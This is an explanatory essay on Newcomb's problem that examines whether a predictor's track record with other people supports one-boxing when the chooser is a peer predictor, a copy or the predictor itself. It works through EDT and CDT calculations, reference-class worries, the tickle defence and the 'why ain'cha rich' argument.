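# Newcomb's problem when the predictor is itself the chooser: what a record of past accuracy shows

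## What is the problem, and how can the predictor and the chooser be the same?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A chooser picks between two options after a predictor has forecast the pick and set the prizes based on that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since, because two principles of choice that agree in almost every other case give different answers in this one.

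In most versions of the problem, the predictor is a superior being and the chooser is an ordinary person, who trusts the forecast because the predictor has an excellent record with other ordinary people. But the chooser could also be a predictor, such as a rival with equal powers, a duplicate of the predictor, or the person who made the forecast last week. The predictor's past successes then come from players unlike the current chooser, so it is no longer obvious how strongly they support trusting the new forecast.

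### The boxes and the payoffs

Nozick gave a compact version of the set-up in 1974, when he answered readers' letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, an instalment of Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. There are two boxes. One holds $1,000 and, in most later versions, is transparent. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. It does this before the choice, and the chooser knows the rules but not the prediction.

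| | Opaque box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick added a rule that if the predictor expects the chooser to decide by some random event, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. This blocks the easiest way to defeat the prediction, which is to flip a coin. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calls the rule unmotivated and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms.

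David Lewis (1979) pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prediction could come during the choice, or even after it, without changing the character of the problem. The essential condition is that nothing the chooser does now can affect whether the million is there, and making the prediction early is just a good way to ensure this. The chooser's ignorance of the prediction is a separate condition, which keeps the prediction from influencing the choice.

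### The argument from the predictor's record

A standard reason for a chooser to trust the prediction is the predictor's past accuracy. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor, a superintelligence named Omega, has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. Everyone who took both boxes found the opaque one empty, and everyone who took only the opaque one found a million dollars in it.

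This record needs to cover both one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose that 95 of 100 players one-box, and that a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 95 times, but it is wrong about all five two-boxers, who each get $1,001,000. A high overall score is therefore no reason to one-box. Neal credits this point to the philosopher Isaac Levi and, like most writers, deals with it by requiring that the predictor be about equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

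With that in place, the track-record argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor has nearly always been right, about past one-boxers and about past two-boxers.
2. The present chooser is like those players in the ways that matter, so the predictor is probably right this time too, whichever option the chooser takes.
3. So one-boxing probably goes with $1,000,000, and two-boxing probably goes with $1,000.
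4. A chooser should take the option with the higher expected payoff, given that the chooser takes it.
5. So the chooser should one-box.

The argument can be rejected at two points. One is premise 2, which infers a probability about one person from a frequency among other people. Neal treats this step as a separate condition, that nothing the chooser knows, including how their own deliberation has gone, should change the probability that the prediction is correct given either option. An ordinary player may well meet that condition, but a chooser who can predict has at least one unusual piece of self-knowledge that might violate it.

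Premise 4 is the other place, and people who reject it can grant everything above it. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, argues that it begs the question, because "expected return" in this sense is simply the quantity that one side of the dispute tells choosers to maximize. (One-boxers have a further argument, from the fact that they tend to end up richer, which needs separate treatment.)

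### The dominance argument

Two-boxers argue that the choice can't change whether the million is in the opaque box. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 either way, so they conclude that the chooser should two-box. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

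Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. His reasoning fails because studying makes passing more likely. Dominance therefore needs a restriction that rules out the student's argument, and the question is which one.

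One candidate is that the states of the world must be *probabilistically* independent of the options. That would rule out the two-boxer along with the student, since a full box is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Many of Gardner's correspondents took this line. They noted that one can redraw the table so that its columns are independent of the choice, and then no option dominates:

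| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Nozick had considered this restriction in 1969 and rejected it, and he repeated his reason in Gardner's column. In his example, a man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for the disease also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. The son's career is evidence about who his father is, but it has no effect on who his father is. Nozick concluded that the right restriction on dominance is that the options must not *influence* the states, and two-boxing passes that test.

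He cautioned that a clear case can't settle an unclear one by itself, since whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also change its answer. Gardner's readers leaned the other way. Of the first 148 who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and the rest proposed some form of cheating or thought the story made no sense.

### Two theories, two sums

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) generalize these arguments. Under both, the chooser should take the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff, but the two theories use different probabilities to calculate it.

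EDT uses the probability of each state *given* the act. Where A is an act, S ranges over the states of the world and u is the value of the outcome:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

V measures how good the news would be that one had done A. CDT is about what the act would bring about. In Lewis's version it weighs the outcomes by the plain probability of each "dependency hypothesis" K, a full account of how the things the chooser cares about do and do not depend on the present act:

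U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

An older version, by Robert Stalnaker and by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, uses the probability that a given outcome *would* result if the chooser were to do A. According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the two versions must agree, roughly, whenever there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because whether the box is full or empty fixes the payoff of each option, and "full" and "empty" can serve as the two hypotheses.

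Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts the contrast between EDT and CDT in statistical terms. Under EDT, the value of one-boxing is the average payoff among people who in fact one-box, whereas under CDT it is the average payoff if an outside intervention made everyone one-box without changing the predictions.

Now the numbers. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.9, whichever option the chooser takes. Then for EDT:

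V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing wins easily. For CDT, let p be the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full:

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in the comparison at all.

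How accurate must the predictor be before the theories disagree? Write R for its accuracy. One-boxing has the higher V when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin is enough.

Lewis gave the general form. Let r be the small prize divided by the large one, and let the predictor's accuracy be a for one-boxers and b for two-boxers. Then V is higher for one-boxing when a > r + (1 − b), that is, when the average of a and b exceeds (1 + r)/2. With prizes of a thousand and a million, r is 0.001 and the threshold is again 0.5005. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would rise only to 0.55. The lazy predictor from earlier has a = 1 and b = 0. Their average is 0.5, so a follower of EDT would two-box against it despite its score of 95 per cent.

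Nozick believed that near-certainty was crucial to the puzzle, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal disagrees, and thinks many people would still take only one box. He grants that very high accuracy helps with premise 2, because a player can easily imagine being among the 10 per cent whom a predictor gets wrong, but much less easily among the 0.01 per cent.

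Because the threshold is low, a special feature of the chooser, such as being a predictor, changes EDT's answer only if it brings the predictor's accuracy down almost to chance or gives the chooser some other information about what is in the box. Suppose the feature cuts the accuracy from 0.99 to 0.7. Under EDT, one-boxing is still worth $700,000 and two-boxing $301,000. CDT's answer is two-boxing at either accuracy.

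### Getting the million and beating the predictor

To *beat* the predictor in Newcomb's problem is to make its prediction false and profit from the error. The chooser does this only by taking both boxes when the opaque box is full, for a total of $1,001,000. A one-boxer who gets the million has not beaten the predictor, because the predictor expected that choice. A one-boxer who finds the box empty has proved the predictor wrong but gets nothing.

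Beating the predictor by taking both boxes after it has forecast one-boxing brings in only $1,000 more than taking just the opaque box. Gregory Benford, who worked with Newcomb, and David Wolpert report in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that Newcomb himself said he would just take the opaque box: "why fight a God-like being?"

A two-boxer need not be trying to outwit the predictor. She expects to find the opaque box empty and to leave with $1,000. She takes both boxes because, whether the opaque box is full or empty, she gets $1,000 more that way. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to Gardner read this dominance argument as a plan to trick the predictor, and objected that the predictor would have seen it coming. Nozick replied that this makes things too simple. Some readers did hope to beat the predictor by sincerely settling on one-boxing while it was gathering its data, then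 changing their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit. Isaac Asimov would take both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will, knowing that it would almost certainly cost him a million dollars.

The distinction affects how to read a record, because only two-boxers can beat a predictor. If all 100 of Omega's players had one-boxed, its perfect score would include no choice that could have beaten it.

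### Three ways for the predictor and the chooser to be the same

"The same" could mean the same in power, the same in design, or one and the same person. These make for quite different problems.

(a) *The chooser is a peer predictor.* This is a separate agent with the same powers as the one that fills the boxes, so it could have predicted ordinary players just as well. As the chooser, it can try to work out what the other agent predicted. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, describes a related problem. Once a predictor tells an agent its prediction, the outcome depends on how the agent responds, so the predictor must either keep the prediction to itself or risk being wrong. A peer might not need to be told. The record of past accuracy might not carry over to a peer, because the players who produced it had no way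 to work out the prediction before they chose.

(b) *The chooser is a copy of the predictor.* A copy is a duplicate or a simulation that runs the same decision process. Lewis thought the best way to predict a choice was to put a replica of the chooser in a replica of the predicament and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer. Scott Aaronson went further in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), arguing that predicting a person's choice in Newcomb's problem is "you-complete", meaning that anything able to do it reliably must contain a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of that person. If he is right, the predictor in the ordinary problem already contains a copy of the chooser. In case (b) the predictor is itself like the chooser, so it could make its forecast by working out what it would do in the chooser's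 place. Its record might not carry over to a copy, because the record measures how well it predicts other people, while agreement between copies depends on how closely they and their situations match.

(c) *One person makes the prediction and later the choice.* On Monday a woman forecasts what she will do on Friday and fills the opaque box accordingly. On Friday she chooses. Lewis's condition holds, since nothing she does on Friday can affect what she put in the box on Monday. But unless she has forgotten Monday, she knows what is in the box, so the condition that the chooser not know the forecast fails. Even if she has forgotten, she could have formed an intention on Monday along with the forecast, and the intention may have lasted. Her record of predicting other people's choices might not carry over to her own, because those people neither made the predictions themselves nor could remember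 them when they chose.

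## Does a record of predicting other people apply to the person now choosing?

In a reversed version of the earlier lazy predictor case, 95 of the 100 players took both boxes, and the predictor forecast two-boxing for everyone. It was again right 95 times, but it never put a million dollars in anyone's box, so the five one-boxers got nothing, and the next one-boxer would also get nothing.

Neal reports that Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, argued that the solution to Newcomb's problem is indeterminate if we assume only that the predictor is very likely to be right overall.

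With five one-boxers and 95 correct forecasts, the predictor may have been right about any number of the one-boxers, from none to all five. Suppose it was right about one. Then it was right about 94 of the 95 two-boxers, and the average payoffs were $200,000 for one-boxing and about $11,500 for two-boxing. So EDT favours two-boxing only if the predictor was wrong about all five one-boxers. With these prizes, Levi's gap is narrow, but five people are a small sample for estimating a frequency, and one success among them could easily be luck.

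Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker's recollection that his first reaction to the problem was that surely almost everyone would take both boxes. If so, a predictor could be about 90 per cent accurate by forecasting two-boxing for everybody. Stalnaker soon learned that he was wrong about other people, but anyone who expects what he first expected has no reason to find a 90 per cent record impressive.

### Which group does the frequency come from?

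Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, gave his predictor two kinds of past success. It had often correctly predicted the reader's own choices and, as far as the reader knew, had never been wrong about them. It had also often correctly predicted what other people, "many of whom are similar to you", did in this same situation.

Levi's difficulty can arise even with the reader's own history, which seems like better evidence than a record of predicting other people. If someone does the same thing 99 times in 100, a predictor could be right 99 times in 100 by always predicting that, without being able to tell when the exception will come. Its forecast would fail when the person makes a choice that is out of character.

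How strongly a predictor's record with other people counts as evidence about the person now choosing depends on which people are similar to her. Each person belongs to many groups, and the predictor's accuracy can differ from group to group. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. A woman about to choose between the boxes is an adult, a Canadian, a statistician and perhaps someone who has just thought of a new argument for two-boxing. The predictor may have done well with adults but badly with people who have just thought of new arguments.

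Levi returned to the general question in a short 1996 comment (abstract on PhilPapers) criticizing an article on base rates, the frequencies known for a group before learning anything particular about the member in question. He complained that its author paid too little attention to the difference between requiring people to equate their probability with a base rate and permitting them to. He added that the precision of a base rate interacts with information about the reference class, and that a person's probability might be indeterminate. The track-record argument needs a requirement. If the record merely permits a chooser to assign a probability of 0.99 to a correct forecast, another chooser with the same evidence could assign a lower probability without making a mistake.

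Some records don't support a conclusion about the person now choosing. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing, but they agree that a chooser should ignore a run of lucky guesses and take both boxes. Their argument for one-boxing requires that the predictor's success be no accident, so that the predictor would also have been right in cases that never occurred. The chooser needn't know how the predictor succeeds.

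### The observer's probability and the chooser's

Neal keeps two probabilities apart. Let A₁ and A₂ be the acts of taking one box and taking two, and let C be the event that the prediction is correct. His condition (i) is about what an outside observer would believe, going by such things as past frequencies:

Pr_o(C | A₁) = Pr_o(C | A₂) = R

Condition (k) is about the chooser:

Pr_s(C | A₁ & B) = Pr_s(C | A₂ & B) = R

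B is everything the chooser knows that could bear on the matter. Neal's examples include living in Paris, having a headache, having hated a decision theory course, and initially leaning towards one box. He lets both sets of probabilities differ slightly from R, since nobody knows a predictor's accuracy exactly.

EDT's calculations use the chooser's probabilities, so a chooser may use the observer's figure in them only if condition (k) holds. Ellery Eells drew a similar distinction in 1981, between beliefs about a randomly selected player and beliefs about the particular person deliberating.

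Condition (k) can hold even where condition (i) fails badly. Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, according to what most people in the population would do. Its accuracy is 100 per cent for one of the two acts and zero for the other, as with the predictor that always forecast two-boxing. But suppose that the chooser doesn't know which act is the popular one. She knows only that the share of one-boxers is either 0.8 or 0.2, finds the two equally likely, and thinks of herself as typical. If she one-boxes, her probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

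(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and by the same reasoning two-boxing would make her 80 per cent sure that two-boxers are the majority. For her the prediction is 0.8 accurate whichever act she chooses. An observer who knows the population would never say so. So Levi's lopsided predictor is worthless as evidence to someone who knows which way it leans, and quite good evidence to someone who doesn't.

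### A predictor that sorts people into categories

To find out when condition (k) holds, Neal considers a predictor with no extraordinary powers. It sorts players by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It then bases its predictions on how often people in each category one-box.

Collecting those rates requires some deception, because people's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money. Neal's predictor runs a pilot study in which it convinces people, falsely, that it already has accuracy R. If their choices don't allow that accuracy, it tries again with new people and a lower R. It stops when it can deliver the accuracy it announces. Later players then have a true belief about its accuracy, based on good evidence.

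An experiment suggests that this could work modestly well. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a computer program had used their answers to several dozen earlier questions to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem with small stakes. They also told them that 92 per cent of one-boxers had found the larger prize, against 17 per cent of two-boxers. No such program existed. Sixty-five per cent of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky derived and tested the rule on the same 40 people. Still, even an accuracy of 0.6 would be well above EDT's threshold.

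Here is his main numerical example, with two categories of player:

| Category | Share of players | Share who one-box | Chance that the predictor fills the opaque box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.139 |
| Smaller | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 |

The last column needs explaining. The obvious rule is to forecast whatever most people in the category do, which means two-boxing for the larger group and one-boxing for the smaller. One-boxers make up 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.15 of all players, and those in the smaller group make up 0.11. The rule therefore correctly predicts 0.11 / 0.15 = 73.3 per cent of one-boxers, compared with 89.4 per cent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, the predictor has to forecast one-boxing for some randomly chosen members of the larger group. If each member has a 0.139 chance of being chosen, accuracy is 77.0 per cent for both one-boxers and two-boxers,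 the highest equal accuracy these categories allow.

Now take a chooser who knows the whole table but doesn't know which category she is in. This isn't far-fetched if the categories depend on brain volume or a gene. Her choice is evidence about her category. If she one-boxes, the probability that she belongs to the smaller group rises from 0.2 to 0.11/0.15, or 0.733. If she two-boxes, it falls to 0.106. Hence

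P(box full | one-boxing) = 0.267 × 0.139 + 0.733 × 1 = 0.770

P(box full | two-boxing) = 0.894 × 0.139 + 0.106 × 1 = 0.230

The record applies to her exactly. Under EDT, the expected value is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing. She knows every detail of how the predictor works, but that does not weaken the argument from its record.

Then she learns that she is in the larger group. The chance that her box is full is now 0.139, whichever act she chooses, because the predictor looked only at her category. EDT values one-boxing at $139,000 and two-boxing at $140,000. If she learns instead that she is in the smaller group, the figures are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Either way, a follower of EDT takes both boxes. Her category *screens off* her choice from the prediction, which means that once she knows the category, her choice is no further evidence of what the predictor did. The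 predictor's record is still 0.770, but it no longer gives her any information about her own case.

Viger and colleagues tell a story that fits this pattern, though they meant it to favour one-boxing. On a television show, an oracle with a 99 per cent record interviews a philosophy graduate student and asks only whether she is one. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Neal objects that she could have worked out beforehand that it would be empty, since she knew the oracle's only question and knew that her classmates scoffed at one-boxers. Her case violates condition (k). It would satisfy the condition if she were new to the department and had no idea how philosophers choose.

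Many cases fall between knowing nothing and knowing the rule. In one, the chooser knows her category and the size of each category, but not how often the people in each one-box. Neal gives her a uniform prior over the unknown rates, restricted to those that make an accuracy of 0.7 possible. If the two categories are the same size, her probability that the prediction is correct stays at 0.7. If their sizes are 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.717 if she is in the larger category and 0.631 if she is in the smaller.

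Priors that lean towards one act can make the two figures differ much more. In the most extreme case that Neal tabulates, a member of the smaller category should think the prediction 76.9 per cent likely to be correct if she one-boxes and only 28.7 per cent likely if she two-boxes. This clearly violates condition (k), yet EDT still recommends one-boxing, with an expected payoff of $769,000 against $714,000 for two-boxing. A situation can therefore fail Neal's standard for a proper Newcomb problem by a wide margin and still give a follower of EDT no reason to choose differently.

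In these calculations, Neal's chooser treats herself as a typical member of her category, so she gives herself a probability of one-boxing equal to the category's rate. That step is open to challenge. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that a person can't deliberate about what to do and predict what she will do at the same time. While she deliberates, she may fully believe that she will choose exactly one of her options, but nothing more definite about which. If this restriction also rules out assigning probabilities to her own options, it blocks Neal's derivation. It may not block the conclusion, because EDT uses only the probability of a full box *given* each act. A chooser could take that directly from the behaviour of past players without forming a view about how likely she is to one-box, though she would still need a reason to count herself as one of them.

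### What the chooser knows and the predictor doesn't

Real people know much about themselves that no sorting scheme would capture. Neal thinks this is the biggest threat to condition (k). A chooser might have had an odd religious upbringing that she believes changed how she thinks. Or she might think of an argument for two-boxing that seems clever and unusual to her, and doubt that a predictor who knows only her category could have anticipated it.

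Neal models this with private groups that cut across the predictor's categories, such as people who did or didn't get a headache while deliberating. In the simplest version there are two categories of equal size and two private groups, and the chooser knows where she belongs in both respects. She doesn't know how often people of each sort one-box. The predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7. Her probability that its forecast about her is correct, whichever act she chooses, depends on how common her private trait is:

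| Sizes of the private groups | Chooser in the larger group | Chooser in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.725 | 0.662 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.735 | 0.562 |

This happens because the predictor's data mix the two private groups. Its one-boxing rate for each category mostly reflects people with the common trait. When one of them one-boxes, her choice is fairly good evidence about that rate, and so about the forecast. The choice of someone with the rare trait is weaker evidence. Averaging over both groups gives the overall accuracy, 0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562 ≈ 0.7. A chooser who knows the sizes of the groups but can't tell whether her trait is common or rare should therefore stay at 0.7.

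So private knowledge can make the accuracy that applies to a chooser higher or lower than the record. At an accuracy of 0.562, one-boxing still has the higher expected value under EDT, $562,000 against $439,000. But the accuracy falls as the trait gets rarer. This version of the model treats the one-boxing rates of the two private groups as independent, so as the smaller group shrinks towards zero, its members' choices stop being evidence about the predictor's data. The accuracy for them falls to 0.5, and two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000.

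That result depends heavily on the two rates being unrelated. Neal also tries priors in which some influences act on everyone in a category, whatever their private traits. Under these priors, the choice of someone with a very rare trait is still evidence of how the rest of her category chooses, and the record keeps some of its weight however rare the trait is. How much weight a unique person should give a record therefore depends on how far she thinks the usual influences on choice affect her too.

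Neal suggests that a predictor can reduce these doubts by keeping its categories secret, or by making them narrow enough that apparently unusual people turn out to be common within them. Neither precaution helps against a chooser who randomizes. Suppose half of all players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two kinds apart perfectly. Its accuracy is 0.8. But a player who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can infer that it predicted she would one-box. The prediction is then certainly right if her randomizing device picks one box and certainly wrong if it picks two. Before the device runs, she should still think the predictor 80 per cent likely to be right about her, but this doesn't help her choose, because her act now has no bearing on what is in the box.

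### The tickle defence

Choosers usually know what they want and what they believe, even when they know nothing about categories. Some defenders of EDT think this knowledge is enough to screen off a person's choice from the prediction in nearly every case. The argument began with a medical example.

Susan likes smoking. She believes smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion tends to cause both. Smoking does her no harm, and almost everyone agrees she should smoke. But smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend that she abstain. In *Decision*, Richard Jeffrey describes Newcomb problems in general as cases like this, in which people see their acts as mere symptoms of conditions they would promote or prevent if they could.

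The *tickle defence* is that Susan has already had the bad news. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the "tickle", then she can notice the craving before she decides. Write T for what she notices, L for having the lesion and S for smoking. The defence is that

P(L | S & T) = P(L | T)

Once she knows about the craving, lighting the cigarette tells her nothing further. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should smoke.

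Eells extended this to Newcomb's problem. He argued that a common cause, such as a trait that the predictor detects, can affect a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires. Given those, rationality settles what she does, and whether she has the trait makes no difference to which decision rule she uses. If she also knows her own beliefs and desires, her act is no further evidence about the trait or the prediction. She should therefore take both boxes, and EDT can recommend this without mentioning causes.

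Neal rejects this argument even though he is a two-boxer and it supports his conclusion. He suspects that the tickle defence is an after-the-fact attempt to remove causality from a causal judgement. His main objection is that Eells needs everyone in the population to be perfectly rational, not just to try to be. They must all have settled correctly whether EDT, CDT or something else is the right theory, and fifty-seven years of dispute about Newcomb's problem show that many careful people have got this wrong. If everyone did get it right, they would all choose the same way, and predicting their choices would be trivial.

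Without that assumption, a common cause can affect the choice through the decision rule itself. Suppose everybody enjoys smoking and knows the facts about the lesion, but the lesion inclines people towards a rule like CDT, under which they smoke. People with and without the lesion crave cigarettes equally, so Susan can't tell from her cravings whether she has it. Both groups think they are being rational, and Susan finds out which rule she follows only by deciding. Neal still thinks she should smoke, because smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

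Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, finds this kind of lesion absurd. He argues that if it promotes smoking, it must do so even among people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT already agree for those people, so a lesion that worked by changing their decision rule would have no effect on them. Neal responds by stipulating that everyone knows about the correlation. Ahmed's objection does count against using this story as a model of any likely disease. It has much less force in Newcomb's problem, where the rules already give every player the same relevant beliefs and the same desire for money, so players who choose differently must differ in how they reason.

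*Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (*Synthese*, 1987) raises a different objection to the comparison. It argues that a genetic influence on choice is like a predictor who makes her forecast come true by interfering with the decision, whereas the predictor in a standard Newcomb problem really does forecast it. It concludes that EDT and CDT, properly qualified, disagree only in the standard problem. If so, agreement about Susan is no guide to which boxes a player should take, and neither the tickle defence nor Neal's altered lesion settles that choice.

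Whether a tickle exists also depends on what the predictor looks at. Ahmed guessed that Shafir and Tversky's subjects took the program to be tracking the causes of their initial inclinations. If they believed this, each could feel the inclination, and under EDT all of them should have taken both boxes. Neal accepts that this follows but sees little reason to think they believed it. A predictor who can foresee that someone will change her mind is using more than her first inclination, and the person choosing can't feel a change of mind before it happens.

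### A predictor in the chooser's seat

Suppose now that the chooser is a peer predictor. Unlike the players in the record, she knows how such predictions work, and none of those players was a predictor.

Knowing the predictor's method does little by itself to weaken the track-record argument. The 0.770 record still applied to the chooser who had Neal's whole table, as long as she didn't know her own category. Similarly, a peer predictor may understand exactly how brain volume or a gene goes into the forecast and still not know what the other predictor measured when it examined her. If she knows both the method and her own measurement, she can work out the prediction, or at least its probability, and the record no longer matters to her.

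In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) describes a predictor that has all the data the player has about herself, and possibly more. It uses these data to calculate a probability ω that she will one-box, then fills the opaque box with probability ω. If the predictor has no extra data, ω equals p, the player's own probability that she will one-box. The chance of a full box is then the same whichever act she chooses, so she should take both boxes, even by EDT's method of calculation. If the extra data make the predictor nearly omniscient, she should take only the opaque box.

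Hoang's assumptions also yield a simple expression for the cases in between. The probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds the probability given two-boxing by

Var(ω) / (p × (1 − p))

where Var(ω) is the variance of the predictor's estimate, as seen by a player who doesn't know what extra data it has. With prizes of a thousand and a million, EDT favours one box when this difference is more than 0.001. For a player who is evenly torn, the standard deviation of ω has to be more than about 0.016. In other words, the extra data need only move the predictor's estimate by a percentage point or two from 50 per cent. So equal skill isn't what matters to EDT. A peer predictor who has never examined herself, facing a rival that has, is in much the same position as an ordinary player. If she has seen everything that the rival saw, the rival has no such advantage over her.

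The record does not include her, which raises the reference class problem. The predictor may have been right about adults 99 per cent of the time, but it has never predicted the choice of a predictor. No formula determines which group she should go by, and Levi's distinction suggests that she might be permitted, but not required, to adopt the 0.99. She can still ask how confident she would have to be that the record applies to her before it affected her choice.

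### How much confidence is enough?

Let t be her credence that the record carries over to her, meaning that the prediction is 0.99 accurate whichever act she chooses. Assume that her act is no evidence about whether the record carries over. She gives her remaining credence, 1 − t, to some fallback hypothesis.

First take a fallback on which the forecast is an even guess that has nothing to do with her choice. Her overall probability that the prediction is correct, given either act, is then

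0.99t + 0.5(1 − t) = 0.5 + 0.49t

EDT favours one-boxing when this is more than 0.5005, which requires t, the probability that the record applies to her, to exceed 0.0005/0.49, or about 0.001. The required t is the same if the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone instead of guessing fairly, since that also averages 0.5.

Now suppose that if the record does not carry over to her, she would always defeat the prediction, so the box would be full if she two-boxed and empty if she one-boxed. The prediction is then correct with overall probability 0.99t. EDT favours one-boxing when t > 0.5005/0.99, or about 0.506, so she has to think it more likely than not that the record applies to her.

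For a fallback accuracy f between these cases, the threshold is t > (0.5005 − f)/(0.99 − f):

| Accuracy if the record doesn't carry over | Credence t needed for EDT to favour one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.170 |
| 0.25 | 0.339 |
| 0 | 0.506 |

She may of course take both fallbacks seriously. Let d be her credence that she would defeat the prediction, with whatever is left over going to an uninformative guess. EDT then favours one-boxing when

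0.98t > d + 0.001

An uninformative guess does not affect the comparison. What matters is how her credence that the record applies to her compares with her credence that she would falsify the forecast.

This makes some familiar reasons for ignoring the record look weak, at least for a follower of EDT. "I am not like those other people" is a reason to lower t, but with d at zero she would have to lower it to a thousandth to justify taking both boxes. The tickle defence has the same problem. Suppose a chooser is 99 per cent sure that her beliefs and desires screen off her choice, and thinks that otherwise the 0.99 record applies. Then t = 0.01, and under EDT she should still take one box. She would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure of Eells's argument before it changed what EDT recommends, and a philosophical argument about introspection seldom deserves that much confidence.

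This is partly due to the size of the prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the required accuracy would be 0.55, and t would have to exceed about 0.10 with the even guess and 0.56 with certain defeat. A weaker record also raises the minimum t. With an accuracy of 0.7 and the original prizes, t would have to exceed 0.0025 with the even guess and 0.715 with certain defeat.

None of these thresholds matters to a follower of CDT, who takes both boxes at any value of t. For a follower of EDT the important number is d, since being unlike the people in the record matters very little without some reason to expect the forecast to be false. An ordinary player has no such reason, but a peer predictor might if she can work out what her rival forecast and then do the opposite.

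## Do the winnings of past one-boxers show that one-boxing is right?

Suppose the record does apply to the chooser, so that the prediction about her is 90 per cent likely to be right whichever option she takes. A two-boxer will still say that this gives her no reason to take only one box. One-boxers reply with an argument named after the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Most earlier players who took one box left with a million dollars, most who took both left with a thousand, and everyone could foresee this.

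### The taunt and the first replies

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend the taunt as a serious argument. As Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets it out, it has four steps:

1. One-boxers make more money on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So anyone who follows CDT in Newcomb's problem must take the foreseeably worse option.

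Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to one-box. Their argument is appealing largely because step 1 seems to need no theory of rational choice. A follower of CDT can also add up the winnings.

Gibbard and Harper drew a different moral in 1978, that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards the people she expects to be irrational, then irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor *pre-rewards* irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone acts irrationally.

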